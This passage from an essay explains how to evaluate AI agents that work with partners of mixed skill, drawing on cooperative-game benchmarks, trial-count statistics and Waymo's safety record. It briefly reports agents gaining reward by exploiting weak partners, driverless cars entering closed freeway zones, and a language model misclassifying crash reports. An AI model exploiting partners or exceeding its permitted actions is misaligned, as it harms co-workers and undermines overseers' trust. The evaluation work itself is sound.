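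An evaluator can make a weak partner by replacing some of a strong agent's actions with random ones. This is easy, but it may produce the wrong kind of errors. Hamade and colleagues' chess player, for example, was designed to partner with Maia and lost when paired with an equally weak Stockfish. The cheap models likely to be used in the repository make better test partners. The evaluator can add a few scripted partners with particular faults, such as answering a slightly different question from the one asked.

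Trials with people are slow and hard to repeat, so researchers often use programs trained on records of people instead. For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues used bots trained on more than 147,000 games played by humans. Such bots copy how people treat each other, but people may treat a machine differently, as the Americans in Karpus and colleagues' trust game did.

Chirra and colleagues point out that partners may differ in training run, network design and algorithm without resembling anyone the agent will meet. Traffic simulators have a similar problem. According to the 2026 survey by Rahmani and colleagues, popular simulators either give other drivers simple rules or replay recorded journeys. Rules can reproduce overall traffic patterns but not the full variety of individual drivers, and unusual drivers matter most when testing an agent against partners of mixed ability. Replayed drivers cannot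 react, so if the tested car brakes earlier than the recorded one did, the car behind may drive into it.

Joe-Wong, Yağan and Lin (2024), in *Evaluating Autonomous Vehicles’ Safety Benefits in Mixed Autonomy Scenarios*, found little reliable data on crashes involving automated cars, and concluded that even complex learned models can struggle to capture how vehicles behave. A code repository's owner is better placed to build realistic test partners, because the project's history records what past contributors did. If 8% of real changes break a test and only 2% of the test partners' changes do, the partners are too competent to represent real contributors.

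### Cross-play tables and held-out partners

In a cross-play table, each row is an agent, each column is a partner, and each cell gives the pair's score. Researchers usually fill the table with agents from separate runs of one method. Chirra and colleagues say that high scores between such agents are necessary but not sufficient for working with strangers. For example, agents trained with Off-Belief Learning did well with each other in Hanabi but badly with a community-built bot.

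An average can also hide a setting in which the agent does badly. In the six Overcooked V2 kitchens, Claude Opus 5's programs scored on average 22 points less when paired with programs from other runs than with their own copies. The drop was 17 points or less in five kitchens, but 89 in the sixth, from 209 to 120.

Another approach is to test agents alongside a fixed set of partners that developers cannot train with. Melting Pot, which DeepMind researchers released in 2021, puts the tested agents into many small games with such partners. The tested agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others. But the score counts only the tested agents' own rewards, so agents that gain reward by exploiting weak partners can score well. Evaluators who care about harm to others also have to record the partners' results.

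ZSC-Eval, a 2024 test suite for cooperative games, creates partners by rewarding them for particular habits, then selects a set that requires different responses from the agent. It compares the agent's score with an estimate of the best score possible with each partner, which is especially useful when some partners are weak. Scoring 40 out of a possible 50 with a weak partner is a better result than scoring 60 out of a possible 200 with a strong one, even though the raw score is lower. However, the designers choose which habits to reward, so a good result is evidence only of how well the agent would work with new partners who have similar habits.

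A 2024 contest built on DeepMind's Concordia software also tested language-model agents this way, using unfamiliar characters in written scenarios such as haggling. The characters ran on language models too, so evaluators have to update such tests as models improve, or the characters will stop resembling the agents in use.

### Results by partner skill and by share

Suppose an agent does serious damage in 0.02% of its tasks with competent partners and in 2% with weak ones. If 5% of the partners in a test are weak, the agent does serious damage in about 0.12% of tasks overall. In a repository where 40% of the contributors are weak, the rate would be about 0.8%, nearly seven times as high.

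An owner who has separate results for each skill level can redo this calculation for any mix of partners. But the calculation assumes that each weak partner causes the same amount of trouble no matter how many other weak partners there are, and the stop-and-go waves on the ring road are a reason to doubt that. The evaluator should therefore also vary the share of weak agents, and report the result for the worst combination of skill and share alongside the average.

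### How many trials it takes

If an agent fails independently with probability $p$ in each trial, it has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of completing $n$ trials without a failure. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05$, rounded. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 1% after 300 trials without a failure, and below about 0.1% after 3,000.

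The owner of the payments library would need 60,000 trials to show a failure rate below 0.1% for each of five levels of partner skill, with weak agents making up 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the population, because each of the 20 conditions needs 3,000 trials. At 79 cents a task, the average for the better version of AOrchestra, they would cost about $47,000. Spreading 3,000 trials over all 20 conditions would cost much less, but each condition would get only 150, and 150 trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 2%.

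A plan that allows no failures would also reject very good agents. An agent that fails once in 10,000 trials is ten times better than required, yet it has only a 0.2% chance of getting through 60,000 trials without a failure. The owner can prove the same limit while tolerating a few failures, by fixing the permitted number beforehand and running more trials:

| Failures allowed per condition | Trials per condition | Trials in all 20 conditions | Chance that this agent passes all 20 |
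|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 60,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 95,000 | 18% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 126,000 | 59% |

An owner who wants to approve an agent only for the conditions it passed should first repeat those conditions with fresh trials, because the agent may have passed some of them by luck. With no failures allowed, an agent whose true failure rate was 0.1% in every condition would still pass one condition in 20.

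The trials must also be independent. If the owner runs 30 tasks in each of 100 repositories, and failures within a repository have a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 trials count as only 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.1), or about 770, independent trials. The bound then rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.4%. Running one scenario 3,000 times with the same partner would count as even fewer.

### The attentive driver as a benchmark

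Waymo makes its testing more manageable by focusing on dangerous situations and comparing its software with a model of a good human driver. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes this model driver as always sober and always looking at the danger. Its response times come from data on real drivers, but no real driver is attentive all the time. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it had to respond to someone else's mistake.

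The software must have no more collisions or serious-injury events than the model driver. It must meet this standard in each group of situations, such as vehicles crossing from the side, and also overall for vehicles and overall for pedestrians and cyclists combined, so good results with cars cannot make up for bad results with cyclists. Waymo also gives the model driver faster reactions when pedestrians or cyclists are involved, which makes that part of the test harder.

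Scenarios in which every driver would avoid a collision, or no driver could, are of little use for comparing drivers. Kusano and colleagues therefore vary the model driver's response time and check whether its failure rate changes. If the rate doesn't change significantly within a group of scenarios, they add more scenarios to that group. An evaluator of coding agents could do the same with a strong and a weak reference agent, and drop most of the tasks on which both always succeed.

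This method cannot give a crash rate for ordinary driving, because it does not weight situations by how often they occur. The 2022 version also left out later crashes with third parties, such as when another driver hits the car after it has stopped to avoid someone else. This omission matters when agents differ in ability, because an unusual but correct reaction may surprise others.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), an outside team, combined both kinds of test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They examined Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and found that it had 6 of the 14 skills they tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Developers can use the skills test to see what to fix and the crash rate to see how far the system is from being usable.

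### Crash rates against human drivers

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent. The size of the reduction in injury crashes varies by city:

| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
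|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's cars have more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but their reduction relative to human drivers looks larger in San Francisco because the human rate there is more than three times as high as in Phoenix. The reduction was 96% for injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% for rear-end injury crashes.

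The 3/n rule also helps interpret the zeros in this record. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which is reported as a 100% reduction. But the upper bound on their rate is 3 / 8.6, or about 0.35 per million miles, and the human rate is 0.22, so the record does not rule out that the cars have more of these crashes than human drivers. The evidence is much stronger in Los Angeles, where the cars had no such crashes in 67 million miles. The upper bound there is 0.045, and the human rate is 0.15.

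An independent comparison broadly supports Waymo's figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its paper *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. For these reportable crashes, the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and the rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers. But the Austin figure is based on only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the study's human rate of about four crashes per million miles, human drivers would be expected to have only about two crashes over that distance.

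Analysts object to such comparisons because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). Another objection is that Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upwards to account for the 32% of injury crashes that US regulators estimate go unreported. Without this adjustment, the overall reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%, which is still large.

Many of the cars also have nobody inside to be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes serious enough to involve a clear injury, a tow or an airbag. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human drivers' crashes and 28% of the driverless cars' crashes, or 44% when the driverless car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the difference in severity. But airbags go off in an empty Waymo too, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off were also 82% less frequent, so empty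 cars do not explain the whole safety record.

A harder objection is that the benchmark is an average over all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo has no crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. The road data show that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than the current mix of human drivers, which is a lower standard than the competent and careful driver in UN Regulation 157.

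### The freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driving or testing its cars on the state's freeways, calling its driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three of the company's cars had entered a section of Highway 101 near Burlingame that was closed for construction. Another had apparently tried to get past police cars holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo said the Burlingame incident caused no collisions or injuries, and that the company restricted freeway driving in its other markets as well.

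The problem had occurred before, and the earlier fixes evidently did not solve it. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, counts 13 incidents at construction zones in April and May. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the fault was partly due to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

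Waymo's crash statistics could not have revealed this fault, because they exclude freeways and count only crashes. Including freeway crashes might barely have changed them. Suppose a car meets a closure every 10,000 miles, enters one closure in 20 and injures a worker in one of every 100 it enters. That adds 0.05 injury crashes per million miles, which would lower the overall reduction only from 82% to 81%, even though workers would see the car drive into one in 20 of the closures it met.

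Calculating the failure rate requires the number of closures the cars met, which Waymo's crash tables do not include. Without it, 13 incidents could mean a failure rate of 1% or 50%. After a fix, 300 closures handled correctly would put the rate below 1%, provided they were independent. Three identical cars entering the same closure are closer to one failure than to three because they share a cause, as did the hundreds of cars waiting for help in the San Francisco blackout.

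### Measures for language-model agents

Some of these measures transfer directly to software. An evaluator can set an agent and a competent reference agent the same tasks with the same partners, and knows exactly how many trials each has had. Measuring safety in use is harder:

| Measure for cars | Nearest measure for coding agents | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Performance against an attentive driver | Performance against a competent reference agent | Trials, which the evaluator controls |
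| Injury crashes per million miles | Harmful changes per unit of work | No obvious equivalent of a mile |
| Share of crashes that injure someone | Share of harmful changes that reach customers | Known incidents |
| Entries into closed roads | Actions beyond the agent's permission | Times it met such a limit, if somebody logs them |

Tasks, changes and hours are all poor substitutes for miles when calculating an agent's incident rate. An agent that splits its work into many tiny changes will look safer per change, and an hour spent renaming variables carries less risk than an hour spent editing payment code. Even for cars, mileage data is often missing. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because those companies must report crashes but not miles driven.

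Without mileage data, a researcher can still compare the mix of crashes, as Jang does. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, while for human drivers the two were equally common. A repository's owner could likewise compare how often an agent undoes others' work with how often they undo its work. The comparison is fair only if the agent's own habits do not make others undo its work more often. It also cannot show how common such conflicts are.

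Incident reports also need careful reading, because their writers often have an interest in the outcome. Jang used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify crashes from the companies' written accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven that way. An evaluator who uses a language model to grade agents from their own reports may get similarly biased grades, and should check them against logs that the agents did not write.

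The payments library's owner could begin by logging every time the agent edits a file that somebody else has changed in the past week. If 300 of these encounters cause no damage and are reasonably independent, the rate of damage is probably below 1% per encounter. That figure applies only to one version of the agent and one set of colleagues, so the count has to start again when the test-writing agent's owner switches that agent to a cheaper model.
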